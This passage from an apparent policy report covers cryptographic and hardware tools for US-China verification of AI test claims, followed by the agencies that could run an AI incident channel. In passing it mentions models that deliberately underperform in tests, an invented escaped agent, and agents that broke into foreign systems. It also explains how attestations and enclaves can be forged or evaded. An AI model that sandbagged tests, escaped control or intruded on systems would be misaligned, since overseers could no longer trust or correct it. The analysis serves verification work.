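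This would work only up to the level of the best open-weight model. AISI's results put that level at about the closed frontier of June 2026, so it would not reach GPT-6.2 Astra. It would also depend on each side reporting its results honestly, though a false report would be risky because the other side would have the same model and could notice a ranking that made no sense. The other government could not download a closed model, so it would need another way to check that the developer had run the test it described.

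## Tools for checking claims without revealing secrets

If an American company told Beijing that its closed model had failed every task in a hacking test, Beijing would have no way to check. Handing over the model would let Beijing check the claim, but it would reveal far more than the test result. Cryptographers and chip designers have built tools for showing that a claim is true while keeping the evidence private. But rivals take some risks when they develop such tools together.

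### Which technical work rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment as a precedent and describe four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The work could make AI in general more capable, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets about other sensitive technology, or give the rival a chance to do harm. They rate four areas of work against each risk.

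| Area of work | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification (ways to check claims about AI) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
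| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols do best because the two sides mostly write down what both already know. They include a common definition of an AI incident and rules about who must report what to whom. The main danger is that a country will push for standards that favour its own companies.

Verification is also fairly safe, because the two sides can agree in advance on which facts to check. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. However, a partner could plant a hidden weakness in a jointly built tool and later use it to fake compliance. Publishing the design and paying outsiders to find flaws would make that harder.

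Evaluations raise more concern because a technique that draws out a model's best performance in a test can also make the model more useful afterwards, and a test of hacking ability may itself contain secrets. Shared infrastructure, such as a joint computing centre, is the riskiest because a partner could tamper with the machines or use them for something else.

The researchers used their judgement to rate these broad areas, and they do not advise against cooperating on the riskier ones. A joint test for biased answers would be much less sensitive than a joint test of hacking.

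### Commitments: fixing a record before showing it

A cryptographic commitment is a short code that fixes a document's contents now without revealing them until later. The usual way to make one is with a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a code of fixed length. Changing a single comma produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. If Washington wanted to commit to a statement, it would go like this:

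1. Washington adds a long random number to the statement and computes the code.
2. It sends the code to Beijing, which records when it arrived.
3. Later, Washington sends the statement and the random number.
4. Beijing computes the code again and checks that it matches.

The random number stops Beijing from guessing which statement Washington committed to. Without it, Beijing could compute the code for both "the operation is ours" and "the operation is not ours" and see which one matched.

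Companies already use commitments for flaws found by AI. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Anthropic published codes for many of them and promised to reveal the details once they were fixed. It now keeps a public ledger with a code for each finding. But the "date committed" in the ledger comes from the company's own records, and Anthropic notes that this date can be earlier than the day it computed the code. Outsiders can be sure only that the company had the finding by the time they first saw the code. Two governments should therefore date each commitment by when the receiver got the code.

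Suppose the Californian company in the invented incident computes a code for its test logs at 05:40, when it stops the run, and Washington includes the code in its 06:00 alert. If Beijing receives the logs a month later, it can check that nobody has edited them since the alert. It cannot tell whether anyone, including the AI agent, edited them before 05:40.

The company could also prove that an entry belongs to the log without handing over the whole log. It would compute a code for each entry, combine the codes in pairs, combine the results in pairs, and continue until a single code remained. With 16,384 entries, this takes 14 rounds, and the proof for one entry consists of that entry and 14 other codes. Beijing could see the lines about the Chinese provider and nothing about the rest of the test.

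A dishonest government could commit to two opposite statements and later reveal only the convenient one. To prevent this, the two sides could number their commitments and agree to reveal every one by a set date.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) applies the same idea to arms control. Each warhead would have a "passport" made of commitments, one for each time it moved or changed status. Each new commitment would depend on the earlier ones, so a government could not alter earlier entries without detection. The design combines an American and a Russian hash function and stays secure as long as one of them does. The United States and China could similarly combine an American standard with SM3, the Chinese one. The project's team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

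A party can commit to a false record as well as a true one. Perry and Zhukov expect the warhead records to be accurate because both countries need a reliable inventory for their own use, and keeping a second, false one would be risky. Companies have no similarly long-established discipline for keeping accurate logs of AI tests.

### Private set intersection: comparing two lists

Private set intersection lets two parties learn which items their lists share and how long each list is, but nothing else. For example, if Washington knew about flaws 12, 45 and 70 in a shared catalogue and Beijing knew about 33 and 45, they would learn that they both know about flaw 45, without revealing their other flaws. One common method has each side disguise its items with a secret number.

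Washington, whose secret number is 3, raises each of its flaw numbers to the third power, divides the result by 1,019 and keeps the remainder. Beijing does the same with its secret number, 5. They then exchange the disguised lists, and each side repeats the calculation on the other's list using its own secret number.

| Flaw | Who holds it | After the holder's disguise | After both disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
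| 12 | Washington | 709 | 145 |
| 45 | Washington | 434 | **381** |
| 70 | Washington | 616 | 1,009 |
| 33 | Beijing | 698 | 579 |
| 45 | Beijing | 472 | **381** |

Because the order of the disguises does not matter, flaw 45 becomes 381 on both lists. Anyone could undo the disguises in this example by trying a few small powers, but real systems use numbers far too large for that. If Beijing returns Washington's list in its original order, Washington learns which flaw matched. If Beijing shuffles the list first, Washington learns only that there was one match. *Privacy-Friendly Collaboration for Cyber Threat Mitigation* (2014) defines both versions. Sharing only the count might be an easier first step for two rivals.

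Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues (2023), in *ExTRUST*, designed a system that lets governments compare their secret stocks of flaws. They reason that a flaw known to two governments is a poor weapon, because the other side may already have protected itself. The flaw still endangers both countries, so either government might be willing to have it fixed. The system uses a more general kind of secure computation that also works for larger groups. The researchers estimated that a comparison would take about seven minutes for two states with 1,000 flaws each, and about 49 minutes for five states. These estimates come from a stand-in calculation, but speed is clearly not the main obstacle.

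Matching is hard because both sides have to describe the same flaw in exactly the same way. Reinhold and colleagues build each description from the type of error, the product and the name of the faulty function. If one team calls an error a buffer overflow and the other picks a narrower category, the system misses the match. Vaguer descriptions can make two different flaws appear to match. The researchers would rather miss some matches than report false ones, because a government that revealed a secret flaw after a false match would soon stop taking part.

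If the two sides exchange hashes, each can try to guess the descriptions behind them. In an early version of ExTRUST, every state kept a copy of a shared ledger of hashed descriptions. A state could have hashed thousands of plausible descriptions on its own computers and checked them against the ledger without anyone noticing. Private set intersection prevents this because each comparison needs the other side's help.

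A government can still probe its rival by entering a flaw that it merely suspects and learning from a match that the rival knows about it. It could also pretend to hold a flaw so that the rival would give up that flaw. The two sides could limit the number of entries or require some proof that a flaw is real. Trail of Bits' *Reinventing Vulnerability Disclosure using Zero-knowledge Proofs* (2020) explores a type of proof that could, in principle, show that a flaw is real without revealing it.

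An incident channel could start by comparing the internet addresses of attacking machines, which are easier to match than flaws because they have a standard format. Simply hashing the addresses offers little protection, because the older and still common kind has only about 4.3 billion possible values, and an ordinary computer can try them all. For example, a Chinese CERT could compare a month of suspicious addresses with an American company's test logs without revealing everything that Chinese defenders had noticed. In an emergency like the hypothetical one, just sending the addresses would be quicker.

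### Enclaves: a secret test on a secret model

The closed-model problem involves two secrets. The company doesn't want to reveal its model, and the foreign tester doesn't want to reveal the test. A secure enclave, a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner is not meant to be able to read or alter, could keep both. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype at the University of Cambridge. Applied to two governments, it would work roughly like this:

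1. Both sides inspect the program that will run the test.
2. The enclave starts the program and creates an encryption key. The chip signs an attestation, a statement of which program is running and which key belongs to it.
3. Each side checks the attestation. The company then encrypts its model and the tester encrypts its test, and both send them to the enclave.
4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases a single score.
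5. The chip signs a second attestation that links the score to the hashes of the model and the test.

Releasing only one score limits how much of the model a malicious test could leak through its results. A whole number from 0 to 100 carries less than seven bits of information, far too little to copy a model, although repeated tests would reveal more.

The prototype was slow. The researchers tested a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, compressed to fit into an Amazon enclave, on 500 prompts from each of three ordinary benchmarks.

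| | Enclave on a standard processor | Same model on a graphics processor, without an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Price of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Score on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |

The enclave run cost about 48 times as much. Most of the extra cost came from using a standard processor, and Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times on graphics processors with built-in protection. The lower score comes mainly from compressing the model.

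Even a fifth of the graphics processor's speed might be too slow for a cyber range. One attempt at The Last Ones can use 100 million tokens, which would take about a month at that speed and about 20 months at the prototype's. These figures are rough, since models read tokens faster than they write them. The range's simulated machines would also have to run somewhere that neither side could spy on. A set of short tasks would be a more realistic first trial.

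An attestation shows that a particular file got a particular score, but not that the score reflects the model's full ability, and some models deliberately underperform in tests. It also doesn't show that the company uses the same file elsewhere. Schnabl and colleagues partly address this by having customers also use the model through an enclave and receive an attestation with every answer. A company would have little reason to do that for a model it uses only internally.

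### How researchers have broken commercial enclaves

All of this depends on the chip keeping its signing key secret. In October 2025, researchers showed they could extract such keys from fully updated Intel and AMD systems (The Hacker News, 2025). Their equipment cost less than $1,000 and read the data passing between a server's processor and its memory. An attacker with a stolen key could also run AI work without the protection of Nvidia's graphics processors while making it appear protected. Two other attacks on enclaves had come out weeks before. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix.

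The attack requires physical access to the server. That requirement is a poor defence here, though it is often a reasonable one for a company that rents machines from a cloud provider. If the test ran in an American data centre, the Americans would have that access, and the Chinese government would worry that they had forged the attestation. If it ran in China, the American company would worry about losing its model.

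Running the test on enclaves from several makers would help with forgery, because each side could rely on the enclave it trusted. But every enclave would then contain the model and the test, so breaking into any one of them would expose both. Reinhold and colleagues decided against using enclaves to compare flaws because governments would have to trust the countries that make the chips not to build in hidden access.

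In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. They argue that physical access can often make up for weak technology. In this case, guards from both countries could watch the server from its arrival until they had jointly wiped or destroyed it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs: trusting mathematics instead of a chip

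A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In an AI test, the company would first commit to its model. The tester would then send the questions, and the company would return the answers with a proof that the committed model produced them. Because the commitment comes first, the company cannot switch to a weaker model after seeing the questions.

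This avoids having to trust a chip maker, but it protects only one of the two secrets. The company has to see the questions to run the model on them, so the tester could not safely reuse them.

The proofs also take a lot of computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system, zkLLM, on a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and compared it with a method that needs much less computation.

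| | zkLLM | Lighter method |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prepare the proof | 388 seconds | A few thousandths of a second |
| Time to check it | 2.36 seconds | 0.012 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 183 kilobytes | About 3.4 megabytes |

The lighter method is fast because the company commits to all the intermediate values of the calculation but reveals only those along a path through the network. Cheating elsewhere could go unnoticed, and the proof has to include some of the model's parameters. A company might accept that for an old model, but probably not for its most valuable one.

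Full proofs are impractical for long answers. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a slightly larger Llama model would take about 18 days, plus 23 days of preparatory work. Short tests are more manageable. If each proof covers one token, zkLLM would take about 11 hours to prove 100 multiple-choice answers at the speed in the table. But if a model wrote a million tokens while attacking a cyber range, the proofs would take about 12 years on one machine, and frontier models are far larger than the ones in these measurements.

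Zero-knowledge proofs work better for simple rules about records. Perry and Zhukov use them to show that each update to a warhead's passport follows the treaty, for example that nobody has moved the warhead to a forbidden place, without revealing where it is. In AI, for example, a company could prove that a committed log contained no connection to the Chinese provider's addresses. That would be a stronger denial than the one Washington received from Moscow in 2016, but it would not cover activity the company had failed to log.

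Reinhold, *ExTRUST*'s lead author, has also written a dissertation proposing a technical way for a state to make it plausible that it was not involved in a cyber conflict. Any such method would be hard to apply when attackers rent machines in a third country, as in the invented incident, because the accused government may have no records from those machines.

### Hardware that both sides have inspected

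If the two governments could build or inspect a machine together, neither would have to rely on the other's chips. One option is a small computing cluster that both sides physically guard. Another is a monitoring device that is attached to ordinary AI chips and whose design both sides have examined.

Inspection is difficult because a hidden weakness could be in the design, the software or a single altered device. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open problem how to scan a finished chip and check that it matches its published design. Random sampling would deter some cheating. Suppose inspectors take apart 20 of 100 devices. They have 20 chances to spot a weakness that every device shares, but if only one device has been altered, there is an 80% chance that it is not among the 20.

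The two sides could also run the same calculation on an American machine and a Chinese one and compare the results. For an AI model, the results may differ slightly even when nobody has cheated, because different chips round numbers differently. *DiFR* is one attempt to distinguish these harmless differences from a real change to the model. The comparison would put a copy of the model on a machine the rival built, so it makes more sense for open-weight models than for closed ones.

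Baker and colleagues studied how such tools could help enforce an agreement on AI development. They reviewed existing research, interviewed 18 experts and described six layers of verification, each of which could provide largely independent evidence.

| Layer | What it would do | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Record what the chips run | Some chips have basic versions, but these have serious security problems |
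| Network taps | Compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Could fit existing chips; still needs design and testing |
| Power meters and other sensors | Estimate total chip use and compare it with the declared work | Could fit existing chips; has unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations | Ready, but depends on how loyal the people involved are |
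| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistent accounts | Ready, but people can lie |
| National intelligence | Search for violations independently | Already in use, but hard for others to check |

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually be confident in such a system, but that without much more research, a determined state could probably get around the first three layers. Scher and Thiergart similarly expect most of the mechanisms they studied to need years of development. One of the more promising is a tamper-resistant processor attached to an AI chip, and they think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. Inspectors could start counting chips in data centres immediately if governments let them in.

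In a survey by Gekker and colleagues, security specialists from outside arms control ranked protected computing for AI systems fourth in importance among areas that need progress, and a tamper-proof module for storing a model's parameters eighth.

### Hidden models

A commitment, an attestation or a proof begins with a file that somebody has chosen to submit, so none of them can show that the company or its government has no better model elsewhere. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish checking that declared work follows the rules from checking that there is no undeclared work, which requires knowing where the chips are.

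Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, so the supply chain is fairly easy to watch, while developers may learn to spread a large training run over many ordinary-looking sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes much further, proposing a ban on keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would have continuing access to the chips in those facilities.

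Such controls are mainly meant to detect the training or mass use of powerful models. Baker and colleagues, for example, consider activities that occupy thousands of chips for months. A cyberattack can require far less computing power, because a criminal could run a cheap open-weight model such as DeepSeek V4-Pro on a few rented machines. Even a successful agreement to limit new models would leave existing ones available to attackers.

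### What an incident channel needs now

The United States and China can exchange useful alerts without solving these problems first. An alert about a break-in concerns particular machines at a particular time, and the victim often has some of the evidence already. The tools that help most with such alerts are also the most mature.

| Task | Tool | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| **For an incident channel now** | | |
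| Show that nobody has changed a log since the alert | Commitment | An agreement on when to commit and when to open |
| Compare suspicious addresses or account names | Private set intersection | A shared format and a limit on probing |
| **For comparing closed models** | | |
| Run a secret test on a secret model | Enclave | Faster protected chips and a server that both sides can guard |
| Prove the result of a short test | Zero-knowledge proof | Much lower costs for large models |
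| **For a limit on models later** | | |
| Check declared training and use | Chip features, network taps and sensors | Years of research and testing |
| Look for undeclared work | Chip tracking, inspections and intelligence | Access to data centres, and a way to find chips already sold |

The two national CERTs could try the first two tasks in a drill with invented logs and addresses, so that a mistake would expose no real data. They would first have to agree on formats and procedures, the kind of work Bucknall and colleagues consider least risky. Each CERT could then write its own software from the published specification, so that neither had to run the other's code.

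## Which institutions could run the exchange

Even a drill with invented logs would need someone in each capital who can approve it and someone who can judge the results. In July 2026 the Asia Society found that neither government has an institution that does both, a problem it called the "expertise-authority gap". The people who know how to test AI models mostly lack the power to act on what they find, and the agencies with that power mostly lack the specialists.

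The Asia Society largely blames the gap for the end of the Geneva channel, which did not outlast the Biden administration. This is only partly convincing, because the cyber dialogue that began in 2015 included police, intelligence and technical agencies and also lapsed after a change of president. Skilled staff cannot keep a channel open once leaders lose interest. But an incident channel needs them more than a dialogue does, because someone has to decide within an hour or so whether a set of server logs justifies alerting a minister immediately.

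These are the main bodies for each job in late 2026:

| Job | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | CAISI; the NSA for classified cyber tests | Several research institutes, most of them linked through CnAISDA |
| Cyber defence | CISA; the National Cyber Director coordinates | The national CERT; the internet regulator; the industry and police ministries |
| Intelligence | NSA and other agencies | Ministry of State Security; the armed forces |
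| Diplomacy | Treasury leads; State Department | Vice-Premier He Lifeng leads; Foreign and Commerce ministries |
| Political decision | The president and the White House staff | Xi and the Politburo Standing Committee |

### The American agencies

CAISI knows more about testing frontier models than any other part of the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their systems. But these agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot block a release.

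CAISI has also had a difficult year. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days, over his earlier work at Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent body, NIST, took over as acting director. In June, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while they implemented a new executive order. Its joint assessment with Britain of Kimi K3 still came out in July, so the pause was not complete at first.

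By November CAISI had stopped publishing its research, still had no permanent head and had been officially renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Two former officials told the AP that the administration had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will let politics shape its findings, while others hope it will bring the centre more money and influence. In talks with Beijing, the change would give Chinese officials more reason to doubt a test result that might need White House approval, but it might also help CAISI's staff get a decision from the president's aides more quickly.

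Money would be a problem too. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If it had to run an alert desk with a dozen duty staff, at $200,000 each a year for pay and overheads, the desk would cost $2.4 million, almost a quarter of the budget that also has to fund its model testing.

The NSA has more influence. Under the executive order of June 2026, companies can give the government up to 30 days of access to a "covered frontier model" before releasing it, so that national security agencies and CAISI can assess its hacking ability with a classified benchmark. The Asia Society sees this as the first American framework for judging models by their national security capabilities. It expects resistance from companies that dislike classified testing and from politicians who fear that the voluntary review will become a licensing requirement.

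The review would help less with incidents. Officials would learn what a model can do before its release, but not what it is doing during an incident. A review tied to release dates could also have missed the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

CISA, the cybersecurity agency in the Department of Homeland Security, is better suited to handling stolen passwords and suspicious addresses. It works with the operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, but has little experience testing frontier models. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, runs a White House office that coordinates cyber policy and helped draft the June order. The Asia Society describes the office as making a "major power play" to lead on frontier models, but considers its cyber remit too narrow for the job.

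Treasury leads the talks because Bessent led the trade negotiations. It has a small AI staff and would need other departments' experts in an emergency. The State Department has a bureau for arms control and escalation risks, and its Nuclear Risk Reduction Center already has people on duty at all hours.

On 4 October, Trump added another body, the Super Intelligence Force. Its four leaders are the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office, according to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026). It reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, so it could settle arguments between agencies quickly. But none of the four comes from CAISI, CISA, Treasury or State, which would do most of the work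 in an exchange with China.

### The Chinese agencies

Chinese regulators have more formal power over companies than American ones do. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the registration system that is the main clearance for generative AI services, and it requires security assessments from developers of large language models. An American agency would need a new law to impose the same requirements. But the Chinese regulator mainly controls online information, and its assessments would not necessarily show whether a model can take over a network.

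China's national CERT, CNCERT, works with the regulator and handles technical emergencies. It also helped write version 2.0 of China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, published in September 2025, which covers misuse in cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. The Asia Society considers the framework the closest thing China has to an official list of frontier risks. CNCERT's staff would therefore be familiar with both log files and the terms the Chinese government uses for AI risks.

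Any of several other Chinese bodies might expect to see an American alert, and some might want a say in the reply. The industry ministry sets technical standards and receives companies' reports of software flaws. The Ministry of Public Security investigates cybercrime and oversees the protection of important networks, while the Ministry of State Security handles intelligence. The armed forces have their own cyber units and a separate system for tracking commercial AI.

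The Foreign Ministry can speak for China, but it lacks the technical staff, rank and budget to direct the other institutions. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the new AI dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (2026) reported that the ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the Chinese department responsible, which she did not name. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry said in September that follow-up work would stay within the trade consultations, so Mao probably meant that ministry or He Lifeng's office.

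Before the September talks, a source told Reuters that Beijing might consider Ding Xuexiang instead of He Lifeng. Ding coordinates China's technology and AI policy and sits on the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee. Cai Qi, another member of the committee, is Xi's chief of staff and helps oversee the party commission above the internet regulator, so the Asia Society expects the regulator's warnings about AI to reach top leaders quickly. He Lifeng has strong links to finance, trade and economic planning but does not control the security ministries. If these formal positions reflect real influence, which outsiders cannot easily check, a warning that reached CNCERT might get to Xi faster than one that reached China's chief negotiator.

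### An agency facing a network

CAISI has no direct Chinese counterpart. The usual candidate is CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025 around the AI summit in Paris. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and two policy research bodies, CAICT and CCID. Its senior backers include the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Andrew Yao. CnAISDA does not test models, although several of its members do.

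American testers who wanted to compare methods would therefore have to choose among the network's members, none of which has formal authority to negotiate for the Chinese government. The Asia Society hopes that talks will push Beijing to give a smaller group of these institutes a clear mandate. It also notes that American officials, including CAISI's, have not seriously engaged with Chinese AI safety researchers, even at international meetings that both attended. American officials could start doing so before Beijing reorganises the network.

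Including BAAI would be awkward because the US government put it on the Entity List in 2025. American organisations therefore need a licence to send it goods, software or technology covered by US export rules. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, is also on the list. A listing does not forbid conversation, but testers who brought software or unpublished methods to a meeting could break the rules, and cautious lawyers might advise them not to attend.

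In 2020 and 2022 the Commerce Department changed its rules so that companies could share certain technology with listed organisations while working on international standards. It could write a similar exception for a fixed set of test forms and incident data. Commerce is also CAISI's parent department, which should make it easier for officials to find out what the testers need.

Intelligence agencies pose a different problem because they both defend and attack. The NSA protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and its director also commands the military's Cyber Command. China's Ministry of State Security has a similar double role. If Beijing sends a list of traces from an intrusion, the NSA can use it to protect American companies, but also to learn what Chinese defenders notice. The Asia Society doubts that the NSA should take part in the first talks with China. The agency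 could hardly stay out of an emergency, though, because Washington would have to ask it before denying responsibility for an intrusion.

The two governments could let civilian CERT staff handle the messages and have each side consult its intelligence agencies privately. This would not stop intelligence officers from reading what arrives, particularly in China, where they already have access to reports of software flaws. Each sender would have to assume that the other side's intelligence officers will read everything, and include only details it is willing to let them see.

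The present arrangement also makes the route unnecessarily long. Suppose the Californian company in the invented incident tells CISA about its escaped model. If the warning then follows the political leads, it passes through Treasury, He Lifeng's office, the internet regulator and CNCERT before reaching the Chinese cloud provider. That route takes six handovers, including the company's report, while a direct line from CISA to CNCERT would need only three. If each handover has a 90% chance of avoiding a serious delay, the warning gets through without one 53% of the time by the long route and 73% of the time by the direct line. The 90% is invented, but every extra office adds another chance of delay.

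### How companies would fit in

A government office cannot answer questions about a test run without the company that ran it. In September, the US government suggested that AI labs police themselves and also wanted American and Chinese labs to share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, according to an anonymous source in *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

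Direct sharing would be quick because engineers at the Chinese provider could send suspicious addresses to several American labs and get an answer without waiting for Treasury. But a contact at another company is not enough, as the three days lost between OpenAI and Hugging Face showed. The labs would also need an agreed form for sending traces and a duty to search for them.

The companies would also have to trust each other with commercially valuable information. In June the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model through distillation. Anthropic's records of suspicious prompts might help Moonshot protect its systems, but they could also reveal which patterns Anthropic uses to detect copying. Anthropic would probably want to share addresses and file names but not the prompts.

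Other obstacles are legal:

- **Antitrust.** Competitors can break US law by agreeing to delay a product, and exchanging plans or prices can get them into trouble too. Attack data is much safer. The Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns, and a 2015 law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, added an explicit exemption. Congress let that law lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025 and then renewed it only for short periods. It also excludes foreign powers from its definition of a private entity, so a company that Beijing openly controls might not qualify.
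- **Secrecy.** An American company could not pass on classified findings from the NSA's review of its model. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign police or courts without official approval, so the Chinese provider could not simply send its logs to the FBI.
- **Export law.** American controls on hacking tools make an exception for information that responders need during a cyber incident. That does not remove the separate licence requirement for organisations on the Entity List. Washington showed how far export law can reach in June, when it ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its Fable and Mythos models. It later lifted the order for Fable.

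The governments could deal with much of this by approving in advance the sharing of network addresses, times, file names and the names of affected accounts. Lawyers would then need to examine only unusual requests. Antitrust law is a small obstacle to sharing a network address but a larger one if several labs want to suspend similar models together after an accident. The FTC's chair, who helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force, would be well placed to explain what companies may do.

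An industry body could save the desk from calling every company separately. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded one, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. Other developers are already using the forum to learn the method behind software that Anthropic and the US nuclear weapons agency developed to detect dangerous questions about nuclear technology. During an incident, the forum could send one set of traces to all its members' night staff. It could not search the logs of independent testers or of companies outside its membership. China's nearest equivalent may be the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, whose safety commitments 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024.

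The agreement that Trump reached with AI companies on 29 September does not yet fill this gap. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies promised strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. An auditor could usefully check how quickly a company notices an escaped agent and whom it calls. But the promises are voluntary, and in November the AP reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor them.

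### Four designs for a joint body

The staff numbers below are estimates. The same two countries could adopt more than one design.

| Design | Staff | Powers | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired points of contact | About a dozen in each capital | Acknowledge alerts, send basic facts and ask companies to search their logs | The desk replies quickly but cannot get the facts |
| Standing technical working group | About ten specialists from each side | Agree on formats, compare test methods and run drills | A government cancels meetings during a dispute |
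| Joint incident centre | At least two dozen duty staff, plus interpreters and engineers | Examine evidence together | Each side keeps its best evidence at home |
| Third-country or UN host | About 20 neutral staff | Check, time-stamp and forward messages | The host cannot make a company or government answer |

**Paired points of contact** are the cheapest option and the closest to what the presidents promised. Each government would control its own desk, so neither would have to admit foreign officials to its buildings. A desk's value would depend on its written powers. If the American officer can only forward a message to Treasury, Beijing will get an acknowledgement and then have to wait for a substantive reply. CISA and CNCERT are the obvious choices to run the technical desks, with diplomats on call for anything that might become a crisis.

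A working group would help those desks understand each other. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that their proposed expert talks could later grow into what the OECD calls a trans-governmental network, in which regulators from many countries keep in regular contact, provided the network had no regulatory powers. CAISI would belong in the working group, along with CISA, CNCERT and two or three of the Chinese institutes that test models.

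*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who supports mutual exchange on incident reports and evaluation methods but rejects "being folded passively" into American rules. To meet that condition, American testers would have to share their own methods and results, and each side would need an equal say over the agenda. The exchange could not include the classified American benchmark. CAISI's publishing pause makes an exchange harder, because its published evaluations gave Chinese testers something to study before a meeting.

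**A joint incident centre** would put American and Chinese staff in the same room. A similar arrangement between the United States and Russia worked for about three weeks around New Year 2000, when many people feared that computers would fail because they stored years as two digits. Russian officers sat beside Americans in Colorado and watched missile warning data, so that neither government would mistake a computer fault for an attack. The two countries then agreed to build a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened, partly because of disputes over tax and legal liability.

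The temporary centre only had to determine whether anyone had launched a missile. An AI incident would be much harder to investigate, because staff would need logs from private companies and each government would worry that the other's engineers were learning how its networks work. A permanent centre is therefore a poor place to start. The two countries could instead bring a few engineers together for a week after a serious accident, perhaps in a third country, to review evidence that both had already agreed to release.

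A clear advantage of a third-country or UN host is that it could also warn countries other than the US and China. OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government system and took over a German wiki, and a desk that served only the US and China would not have told Australia or Germany. Cai also argues that a few technological powers should not run AI governance as a closed club. The UN's existing directory of cyber contacts could add a contact for AI incidents without much new infrastructure.

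A host with more duties would face resistance. The Trump administration opposes anything that looks like global governance of AI, and a UN office would look like that even if it only forwarded messages. The host would also add at least one handover to every alert, and its records would attract spies. It might be more useful as a backup. If the direct line failed, or if one government doubted that a message was genuine, a trusted office in Switzerland or Singapore could confirm who had sent it and when.

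The two governments could combine paired desks with a working group without creating a new international organisation. Bessent and He Lifeng would approve the arrangement and handle political disputes, while CISA and CNCERT would exchange technical facts. Washington would also have to tell AI companies which office to call, because they could now plausibly call any of several, such as CISA, CAISI or the FBI. The Asia Society expects the wider architecture to take at least one to two years to emerge, but the governments could appoint the desks much faster. The agreement should also provide for the desks to keep working if the trade talks break down.

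## Why each side distrusts the other, and what follows for an agreement

CISA and the NSA would probably do much of the work on the American side of an incident channel. On 8 September 2026, twelve days before the first AI dialogue, they joined the FBI in publicly accusing six Chinese companies of copying American AI models on an industrial scale. Two weeks earlier, the NSA (2026) had joined a warning about QTFY, a hacking group linked to China that targets military and infrastructure networks. Chinese agencies have made similar accusations against American intelligence, and the people handling alerts in both capitals will know this history.

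### Hacking accusations and denials

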